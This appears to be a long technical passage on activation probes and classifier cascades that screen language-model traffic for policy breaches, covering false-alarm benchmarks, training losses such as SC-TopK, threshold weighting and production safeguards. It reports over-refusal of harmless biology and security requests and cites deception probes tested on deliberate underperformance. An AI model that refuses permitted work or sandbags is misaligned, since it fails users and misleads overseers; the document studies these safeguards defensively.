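Tests like this can reveal problems that ordinary benchmarks miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares jailbreak defences. Two of them led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary maths, science and coding questions on average, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

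But a probe can pass part of XSTest and still flag every text about a dangerous subject. "How can I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word but is about computers. A probe that detects violence as a subject would not flag it, but would flag a history student's harmless question about a famous assassination. The developer should check the probe's results separately on prompts that only share a word with harmful requests and on prompts that share their subject.

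XSTest is also small, with only 250 safe prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% for a classifier called Arbiter, which is consistent with 12 false positives. The true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for its own classifier, but a difference of one percentage point would be only two or three prompts.

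The same problem affects detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, and found an overall AUROC of 0.939. With XSTest's 250 safe prompts as the allowed examples, it caught only 14.5% to 30.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. But 1% of the safe prompts is only 2.5 prompts, so a few unusual ones could change the result considerably.

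#### Larger and newer sets

OR-Bench, released in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, including a harder set of around 1,000. Using language models to write and check the prompts made this scale possible, but some labels may be wrong. FORTRESS, which Scale AI released in 2025, covers national security and public safety. Experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, so it's closer to a set of matched pairs. This makes it more relevant than XSTest for a probe that must distinguish requests on the same dangerous subject.

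Other sets vary different features, such as style. WildJailbreak includes harmless requests written like jailbreaks, for example with a role-play introduction. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. They can show whether a probe flags harmless requests because of their style, but not whether it does so because of their subject.

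FakeHarm, from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), covers 18 types of harmless prompts that look harmful, including definitions, historical discussion, satire and professional contexts. It's a training set, but a developer could use its list of types to plan a test. It includes only prompts that the target model had answered properly. That makes sense for teaching a model when to comply, but a test built this way would leave out the harmless prompts the model handles worst. Several of the types also appear in XSTest, so a probe trained on FakeHarm may do better on XSTest just because it has trained on similar prompts.

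None of these benchmarks uses the developer's own policy, so the developer needs to relabel the prompts before calculating an error rate. Public prompts may have ended up in the training data, so it's best to keep a private test set as well.

### How many allowed examples does a test need?

The earlier figure of about 3,000 allowed examples for a rate below 0.1% comes from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that a probe flags none of *n* independent allowed examples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

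*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The table applies this rule to several tests, assuming that the probe flags nothing.

| Test | Allowed prompts | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% |
| Keyword test by He and colleagues | 448 | 0.67% |
| OR-Bench, harder set | About 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| A set large enough for a 0.1% bound | About 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the probe flags even one example, the developer needs more data to make the same claim. For a bound of 0.1%, one false alarm raises the requirement from about 3,000 examples to about 4,750, and three raise it to about 7,750. The developer also has to set the threshold before looking at the test results. Otherwise, they could get zero false alarms on any test by raising the threshold high enough.

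Generated prompts rarely provide as much evidence as the same number of independent prompts. The keyword test has 448 prompts but only about 64 terms, and a probe that passes a term in one context may well pass it in the others. If the result depended entirely on the term, the test would have only about 64 independent examples, and the bound would be 4.7% instead of 0.67%. Adding terms would then help more than adding contexts.

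The requirement applies to each subject separately, as it does to each language. To claim a rate below 0.1% on each of 20 subjects, a developer would need about 60,000 allowed examples. A more realistic plan is to show that the rate is below 1% on each subject, which takes about 300 examples per subject with no false alarms, and to make the stricter claim only for a large sample of ordinary traffic.

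## Can the training method reduce reliance on keywords?

Changing the training method can also help stop a probe from reacting to single words. He et al. point out that the *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe still raised false alarms even though its training data already contained a lot of harmless material on sensitive subjects. They conclude that the way training combines token scores is also a cause. They show only a few selected examples of these false alarms, and they didn't test whether more or better data would have helped. But they did test changing the training method, which made a large difference in biology.

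### How one word can decide the result

If a text has *T* tokens with scores z₁ to z_T, the three basic aggregation rules are:

- *mean = (z₁ + … + z_T) / T*
- *softmax-weighted score = Σ wₜzₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)*
- *maximum = the largest zₜ*

The softmax weights add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the score, so the result is usually close to the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues believe they were the first to use this rule for activation probes.

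Two ten-word requests can serve as an example, with each word treated as a token. In "Write a crossword clue for the word phishing, eight letters", the word "phishing" scores 6 and every other word scores −2. In "Get Maria to type her password into our fake page", the first four words score −1 each and the last six score 2 each.

| Rule | Crossword clue (allowed) | Fake page (disallowed) |
|---|---|---|
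| Mean | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Softmax-weighted | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| Maximum | 6 | 2 |

With the softmax-weighted score or the maximum, any threshold that catches the fake page also flags the crossword clue. The mean correctly scores the fake page higher than the clue, but Kramár and colleagues found that it missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts.

### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a probe that could stop an answer partway through, but their labels covered whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about how banks word their emails, and only one goes on to request a fake email. If training applies the label to every token equally, the shared opening is labeled disallowed in one example and allowed in the other, so the score that best fits the labels is 50%, even though the opening is harmless in both.

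They made two changes. During training, they replaced each token's score with the average of the last 16, so that one unusual token has less effect. They then calculated a separate loss for every window of 16 tokens and gave higher-scoring windows more weight:

*loss = Σ wₜ × (log loss of window t), where wₜ = exp(window score) / Σ exp(window scores)*

A window that scores −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one that scores 3. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, but a confident false alarm in an allowed conversation adds a lot. Unlike in the softmax-weighted score above, the weights here apply to the losses rather than the scores.

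The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards, with each threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks the probe missed, and combining them worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when it used activations from all layers, and consistently did worse with fewer layers. Two alternative losses based on the highest score so far also did worse.

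All of these comparisons measure missed attacks. They don't show whether the changes reduced false alarms on harmless scientific questions, which this probe flagged more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Requiring more than one high window

He and colleagues argue that the softmax weights still let a few alarming words dominate training. In a disallowed example, most of the weight goes to whichever window already scores highest, so if the word "phishing" produces that window, training strengthens the response to the word. Their alternative, SC-TopK, works as follows:

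1. Score every token and average the scores over windows of 16 tokens, as before.
2. Take the eight highest-scoring windows and average them.
3. Calculate one log loss from this average and the label for the exchange.
4. For allowed examples only, add a penalty for uneven window scores.

The penalty is 0.01 times the variance of the window scores, with higher-scoring windows counting more. For example, windows that score −2, −2, −2 and 2 have a weighted variance of about 4, while four windows that all score −1 have a weighted variance of zero, though both sets average −1. The team did not apply the penalty to disallowed examples because a real breach can be spread over separate parts of a conversation. Applying it to every example generally gave worse results.

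The table shows log-space AUROC as a percentage. The biology columns average two test sets, and the chemistry column averages seven.

| Training objective | Biology, Llama 3.1 | Biology, Qwen3 | Biology, Gemma 2 | Chemistry, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 |
| Sliding-window loss with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 | 79.30 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 |
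| Eight highest windows with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 |

In biology, most of the improvement came from the harder test set, where the allowed texts are also about biology. The averages imply that on Gemma 2, SC-TopK gained about 27 points on this set but only 1 point on the set that compares attacks with general chat. We would expect this if the new objective reduced false alarms caused by the topic.

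The gain in chemistry was much smaller, at 2.75 points on Llama 3.1, which is about the standard deviation between runs. It is probably real, because the objective also added 2.8 to 3.6 points on three sizes of Qwen3. The choice of activations made a bigger difference. Reading the output of each layer's feed-forward network, instead of the running total that the layers add to, improved SC-TopK by 12 points on Llama 3.1 in chemistry.

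The paper also compares different settings on the same biology and chemistry test sets, and the chosen values did best there, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

#### Does the explanation fit?

If the windows in the ten-word examples are two words long, the highest window scores 2 in both requests. Averaging the three highest windows gives 0.7 for the crossword clue and 2 for the fake page, because only two windows can contain the word "phishing".

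The actual settings don't provide this protection. With windows of 16 tokens, one word can appear in 16 overlapping windows, so all eight of the highest-scoring windows may contain the same word and reflect a single piece of evidence. The team found that averaging 16 windows was worse than averaging eight, but didn't report a version that excludes overlapping windows, which would test the explanation more directly.

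Other results also suggest that isolated words may not be the main problem. On the harder biology set with Gemma 2, a probe using the softmax-weighted score reached 73.14%, almost the same as SC-TopK's 73.99%. The mean, which is the rule least affected by a single word, reached only 26.12%. This may be partly because averaging also dilutes real evidence, causing the probe to miss breaches.

The new objective also changes only what the probe learns. He and colleagues tested the sliding-window probe and SC-TopK with the same kind of running average, in which each new score counted for 10%. The difference between the probes' results therefore comes from the weights learned in training, and we don't know exactly which cues those weights emphasise.

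#### What still goes wrong

SC-TopK did only slightly better than the sliding-window probe on the keyword test described earlier. Most probes also failed on the *Plague Inc.* questions. The aim of that game is to spread a disease, so the alarming language isn't confined to one word.

Professional conversations full of technical terms pose a similar problem. He et al. report that sustained expert discussion can produce a steady pattern of activations that resembles malicious planning, especially over many turns. Suppose a security trainer discusses phishing for an hour and every window scores 1.5. The mean, the maximum and the average of the eight highest windows are then all 1.5, and the variance penalty is zero, so combining the scores differently can't help. The probe has to be trained on allowed examples of such conversations to learn to score them lower.

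The team suggests combining evidence from individual passages with a model of how the whole conversation develops. They haven't tested this.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

Another approach is to stop the optimiser from neglecting rare kinds of examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided their training data by label and misleading feature. A phishing dataset would have four groups: disallowed and allowed texts about phishing, and disallowed and allowed texts about other subjects. Training then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

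*loss = the largest of the groups' average losses*

Suppose the data contains 1,980 examples with an average loss of 0.05 and 20 staff handouts with an average loss of 3. The overall average is only 0.08, so ordinary training has little loss left to reduce. Training that minimizes the worst-group loss, which is 3, concentrates on the handouts until another group has a higher loss.

This can fail if the model can memorise its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero. The table shows accuracy on new data for the group with the lowest accuracy. The tasks were to identify birds on misleading backgrounds, identify hair colour when it correlated with gender, and decide whether one sentence followed from another when words such as "never" correlated with contradiction.

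| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training with early stopping reduced average accuracy by about one to four points compared with ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights also worked well for the images but not for the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues trained whole networks, but a probe with thousands of weights could also memorise 20 handouts, so a developer would probably need similar precautions.

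The method needs a subject tag and a policy label for every training example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans (2026)* adds that the validation data needs group labels, and warns that focusing on the worst group can still produce a similarly biased classifier. A language model could probably supply the tags cheaply, since recognising a text about phishing is easier than applying the policy.

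Tags can't make up for missing examples. If the dataset has no allowed texts about phishing, training has no loss on such texts to give more weight to. Models also generalise poorly on small groups. In one of the bird experiments, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

Wrong labels can make the method harmful. In the homework app that bans gambling, the only texts in the "allowed, about gambling" group would be labelling errors. Training would concentrate on these texts because they would have a high loss, and this would teach the probe to ignore a subject that the policy forbids.

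### Removing the topic from the activations

A developer can also remove the topic before training the probe. If *v* is the direction in the activations that corresponds to the topic, the following formula removes it:

*x′ = x − (x · v / v · v) v*

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* uses this formula to remove directions that its probes had learned. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the phishing request was (2, 0.5), the staff handout (2, −0.5) and the recipe (−2, −0.5). Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves 0.5 for the request, which the policy forbids, and −0.5 for the handout and the recipe, which it allows.

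The right direction is difficult to find. If the developer compares phishing requests with recipes, the difference is (4, 1), which includes the policy distinction as well as the topic. Removing this direction turns both activations into (0, 0), so the probe can no longer tell them apart. Comparing handouts with recipes gives (4, 0), which contains only the topic. The developer therefore needs allowed texts about phishing, which would also weaken the shortcut if added to the training data.

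More thorough methods remove everything that a linear classifier could use to identify a concept. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, describes one called LEACE, which does this while changing the activations as little as possible. It notes that removal is ill-defined when a concept has two alternatives and neither means the concept is absent. Removal would be well defined for "about phishing or not" but not for "about banks or about parcels". *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found LEACE reliable for making features harder to learn, but warns that more complex, quadratic methods can backfire.

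The closest tests on safety probes are discouraging. When Fomin removed the directions that best identified his datasets, the probe became slightly worse on unseen datasets. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz removed the directions that accounted for 90% of the signal in a collection of harmless requests, then trained a probe on what remained. Across three models, its AUROC on his main set of pairs was between 0.38 and 0.63, while two other methods fitted to the same collection reached at least 0.94. Schwarz removed much more than one topic, so his result doesn't rule out a narrower removal, but it shows how much useful information a broad one can destroy.

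Removal also depends on how the probe reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer found that removing the harm direction measured at the last token left the harm direction measured with the maximum across the prompt almost intact. The same could be true of a topic direction, so a developer should measure it using the same method the probe will use to read the activations.

#### Keeping the features that transfer

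Choosing which features to keep has worked better, although the evidence comes from deception probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on other forms of deception. They reduced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to the 100 directions in which the training examples varied most. A language model then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each direction and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere.

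Keeping the 19 directions that the language model rated best raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. A search that used labels from the test data found directions that reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on underperformance, so the language model missed many useful ones. Keeping the directions that the original probe relied on most gave no improvement.

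This method needs no topic tags or labels from the new setting, but it can discard a useful direction if the language model misjudges it. The experiment used only one model and one training dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports better transfer from selected directions, which it derives from the personas a model can adopt.

### Is data or method the main limit?

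*The Entanglement Wall* provides the best evidence that data matters more than the training method, because changing the classifier mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Schwarz's broadly trained probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in his main pairs but flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

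Some of this difference comes from the thresholds. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 16% to 30% for logistic regression trained on the broad data. For classifiers trained on matched pairs, it was 4% to 11%, although those classifiers also read the activations differently.

The best evidence for the method comes from He and colleagues, who kept the data fixed and gained almost 17 points in biology on Llama 3.1. The two results are compatible because the training data was so different. Schwarz's classifiers could fit his broad data largely without learning to separate harmful from legitimate work on the same topic. The biology data already had many harmless examples from the field, and a better objective could make more use of them.

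A developer whose data lacks allowed texts on a sensitive subject should therefore collect them before changing the loss. If the data already has them, SC-TopK is worth trying because it needs no new labels. To find out whether the data or the objective matters more for a particular policy, the developer could train a sliding-window probe and an SC-TopK probe, each with and without several thousand extra hard negatives, and compare all four on the same test set. If the extra examples bring the sliding-window probe up to the level of SC-TopK, they can replace the new objective, but if the gap remains, the developer needs both.

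## Where should the threshold sit, and when is flagging a topic acceptable?

After training a probe, the developer has to decide how high a score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more breaches but interrupts more legitimate work. Most of those interruptions can fall on a small group of users, and the developer can't see this from the overall false positive rate.

### How an average hides one group's false alarms

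Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 break the phishing policy. Another 20,000 are allowed requests about phishing, and the rest are allowed requests about other topics.

| Allowed requests | Number | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| About phishing | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| About other subjects | 979,900 | 0.1% | 980 |
| All | 999,900 | 0.3% | 2,980 |

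The overall false alarm rate is only 0.3%, but two thirds of the false alarms fall on 2% of the traffic. A security trainer who sends 50 allowed requests about phishing a day would get about five false alarms a day, compared with one every 20 days for someone who sends the same number of requests about other subjects.

A different probe with nearly the same overall false-alarm rate might flag 0.3% of allowed requests on every subject. Only 60 of its about 3,000 false alarms would concern phishing, so the trainer could use this probe but not the other one.

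The overall rate can also improve because false alarms drive users away, even though the probe is no better. If half of the people who ask about phishing leave and other requests take their place, the first probe's overall rate falls from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What error weights accept

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on different datasets:

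*weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights*

A missed attack has a weight of 5, a flagged hard negative 2, and a flagged ordinary request 50. The team wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary requests, but accepted occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

With these weights, catching one more percentage point of attacks justifies flagging up to 2.5 more points of hard negatives, or 0.1 more points of ordinary traffic. In the million requests above, one point of the breaches is a single request, and to catch it the developer would accept up to 500 more false alarms on phishing requests or roughly 980 on other subjects.

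Each false alarm about phishing therefore counts about twice as much as one on another subject, despite the lower weight, because the weights apply to rates and one percentage point of a small group contains few requests. If requests about phishing made up more than about 4% of allowed traffic, a false alarm about phishing would count for less than one on another subject. A developer who uses these weights should redo this calculation for their own traffic.

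Small changes in the error weights can change which classifier looks best. On the short test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of attacks. Gemini flagged fewer ordinary prompts (0.3% against 0.7%) but more hard negatives (14.09% against 6.71%). With a weight of 2 for hard negatives, the weighted errors on these three datasets total 86 for Gemini and 91 for the probe, so Gemini is better. Raising that weight to 4 changes the totals to 114 and 105, which makes the probe better.

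Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. They published results for both weights. The table shows some of the errors of the selected probe design.

| Data | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short hard negatives | Flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
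| Multi-turn hard negatives | Flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Automated red teaming | Missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

With the lower weight, the design flags less than a third as many short hard negatives but misses about twice as many short attacks. The lower weight also moves Gemini 2.5 Flash from first to eighth in the classifier ranking, partly because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. A plain attention probe rises from ninth to third, although it misses 92% of long attacks.

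A single weighted score can therefore hide a serious failure, just as an overall false positive rate can. The developer could instead set a limit for each group, such as 1% for allowed requests about phishing and 0.1% for the rest, then choose the threshold that misses the fewest breaches within those limits. But results jump when a probe barely crosses a limit, as Kramár and colleagues found when they tried fixed cutoffs. It's safest to check each group's error rates before trusting either method.

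### Calibrating on general chat

Many developers set the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of ordinary conversations. For their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues used 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. This makes classifiers easy to compare, but it places only a loose limit on false alarms about one subject:

*highest possible rate on the subject = overall rate / subject's share of the sample*

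If 1% of the conversations are about biology, a classifier can flag 10% of those biology conversations and still meet the 0.1% target. If only 0.2% are about biology, it can flag half of them. This is how the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* could meet the same target as the separate classifiers and still flag harmless scientific requests more often. The paper doesn't report how much more often.

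The developer can add a second calibration sample of only allowed requests from specialists. Suppose the general sample requires a threshold of 1.2 to meet its target and the specialist sample requires 2.0. A threshold of 2.0 meets both targets, but the probe then misses every breach that scores between 1.2 and 2.0. If there are many, the developer needs a better probe or a less drastic response to a flag than blocking.

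### Letting a second model decide

In a two-stage system, a first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a slower model that can judge them against the policy. A flag from the first stage adds some computation and perhaps a short delay, so the first stage can use a much lower threshold.

Suppose the first stage flags everything about phishing and 1% of everything else. It then sends about 29,900 of the million requests, or about 3%, to the second stage. If the first stage blocked these requests itself, nearly every block would be a false alarm. If the second stage instead wrongly blocks 1% of the allowed requests it receives, about 300 false alarms remain, 200 of them about phishing. The false positive rate on allowed phishing requests is then 1%, even though the first stage detects little more than the topic.

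Flagging a topic is acceptable in this arrangement if the second stage clears allowed requests. The second stage needs testing on hard negatives, because a larger model isn't necessarily better at clearing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the short hard negatives in Google DeepMind's tests. A second stage with that error rate would block about 2,800 of the 20,000 allowed requests about phishing, more than the single probe at the start of this section did.

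The second stage also can't recover breaches that it never receives:

*share of breaches caught = share the first stage passes on × share of those the second stage catches*

If the first stage passes 96% of harmful requests to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 86%. A first stage that looks for the topic will miss requests that conceal it, such as the "note from payroll" that never mentions phishing. These requests belong in the first stage's test data even if the second stage would recognise them easily.

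#### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending Gemini more requests made the results worse.

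The evidence for better accuracy is weak because the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The cost saving is more certain because Gemini checks only a small share of requests, though the paper gives that share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

This design is less suitable for a probe that relies on topic. If the probe gives a phishing handout a very high score, the system flags it without sending it to Gemini. A developer can avoid this by removing the upper threshold, so that every suspicious request gets a second check.

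#### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues send every exchange above the probe's threshold to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In their month-long shadow deployment, which scored real traffic without acting on the results, the probe escalated 5.5% of requests and the classifier flagged 0.05%. That is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million requests, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

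The next table compares this system with three others that the team evaluated.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses by far the least compute, and human testers found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per attempt in it. However, it refused more traffic than two of the alternatives. The systems guarded different models, so their traffic may not be fully comparable.

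These are shares of all traffic, so they include any real breaches and aren't false positive rates. They also don't show whose requests were flagged. If all 500 flags were on harmless requests in a field that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, specialists in that field would have 10% of their requests flagged.

The second stage doesn't decide alone, either. The final score combines the raw scores of both stages:

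*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Suppose a harmless biology question scores 4 on the probe because of its topic and −4 on the classifier, which corresponds to about a 2% probability of a breach. The final score is 0.4, so a threshold of 0 would flag the question despite the classifier's low score. Combining scores helped the team catch more attacks because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But it also lets a topic shortcut in the probe affect the final decision, so it works better with a probe trained to detect breaches than with one that mainly detects a topic.

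### What developers report about legitimate work

OpenAI published error rates for both stages of its biology safeguards in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The first stage only detects the topic, and the second, a reasoning model, makes the decision. OpenAI reused both models from its earlier agent product, described in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
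|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged examples that belong in the target category. For every 100 restricted examples in its test, the reasoning model caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 allowed ones. We can't calculate the false positive rate from these figures because the card doesn't include the total number of allowed examples. The test consisted of borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the model probably does better on everyday biology questions. OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

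Sometimes the policy itself calls for blocking legitimate work, so the block isn't a false alarm. OpenAI's category of high-risk "dual use" biology covers detailed help that could serve good or harmful purposes, and explicitly includes some vaccine and drug research. If the system blocks a vaccine researcher under that rule, the label is correct and retraining the probe won't help. The developer has to change the rule or give the researcher a different level of access.

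#### Safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system whose first stage uses probes, which the company calls activation classifiers. Content goes to a reasoning model if either a probe or an older topic classifier flags it. In some higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. If the check clears the answer, it continues, so a false alarm only delays it.

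SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. Some of these refusals may come from Astra itself rather than the monitors, because the test counts both.

The same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests in general. But in OpenAI's own biology test of the model without its monitors, the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. A biologist is therefore likely to see more harmless requests refused, despite the general improvement.

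Legitimate security work faces similar problems. Before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than the company intended in the long run, and that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI's main remedy is to give verified defenders different access. On tasks that involve showing whether a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work. A better threshold alone couldn't produce this difference, because the same request can be acceptable from a verified defender and restricted for everyone else. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk.

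### Learning from flagged traffic

Once a probe is in use, the text it flags is a convenient source of new training examples, especially hard negatives, since every false alarm is an example of allowed text that the probe wrongly flagged as a breach. In a two-stage system, the second stage has already judged the flagged text, but people should check a sample of its decisions before training on them.

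A dataset built only from flagged cases is biased. Suppose the probe in the opening example catches 90 of the 100 breaches. Reviewers who read only the texts it flags will see 3,070 texts but none of the 10 breaches it missed, so the probe will appear to catch every breach.

Selecting only flagged texts can reverse the apparent link between a word and breaches. Suppose that 2,020 of the flagged texts contain "phishing" and 40 of these are breaches, or 2%. Of the other 1,050, 50 are breaches, or about 5%. The second rate is higher because the probe flags texts without the word only when they contain other strong evidence of a breach. A new probe trained only on the flagged texts could learn to treat "phishing" as a sign of an allowed request, although the word makes a breach more likely in the traffic as a whole.

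#### Finding what the probe missed

A random sample of unflagged traffic avoids this bias, but breaches are so rare that a sample of 1,000 requests would have only about a 1% chance of containing one of the 10. A more efficient method is to review more of the texts where misses are likely, such as those just below the threshold or on the policy's subject, and to record each text's probability of being sampled.

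For example, about 18,000 unflagged requests are about phishing. If reviewers read a random tenth of them and find one breach, that suggests about ten in the whole group, though the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 50. Reviewers still need to read a small random sample of all other unflagged traffic, because a search by topic can't find breaches that conceal the topic.

OpenAI's evaluation data for Astra's monitors shows one way to fill such gaps. According to OpenAI, the data combines difficult cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet observed in production. A developer can use the same mixture for training, as long as the training and test examples are separate. If the test set includes past misses, the version that missed them will do badly on them because they were chosen for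 that reason. Those examples show whether a new version fixes known failures, but not whether it is better overall.

#### Appeals and changes to the policy

Appeals help developers find false alarms that reviewers or a second model would wrongly uphold. But they don't help find missed breaches, and people who give up after a flag never appeal. Developers may also lack access to some customers' traffic. For instance, OpenAI screens the model's answers for business customers with a zero-retention agreement but doesn't keep them, so false alarms for these customers are harder to study. If many specialists work for such customers, the developer may need to commission realistic examples from those specialists instead.

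A successful appeal should change the training label only if the reviewer finds that the text itself was allowed. In that case the label was wrong, and the developer should correct it and look for similar errors. If the request was acceptable only because the user had permission that the text doesn't show, the developer should change that account's access and keep the label. Changing the label would teach the probe to allow the same words from anyone.

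When the policy changes, the labels on old flags and appeals may no longer be right. The developer can use the version records described earlier to find which examples to relabel, but also has to choose the threshold again. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 allowed requests about phishing are mock emails for staff exercises, which an earlier policy had forbidden. A probe trained on the old rule might flag nearly all of them, and these flags alone would make the false positive rate on phishing requests about 15%. Raising the threshold would reduce those false alarms, but the probe would also miss more real phishing requests, so the developer should retrain it on the new labels before choosing a new threshold.
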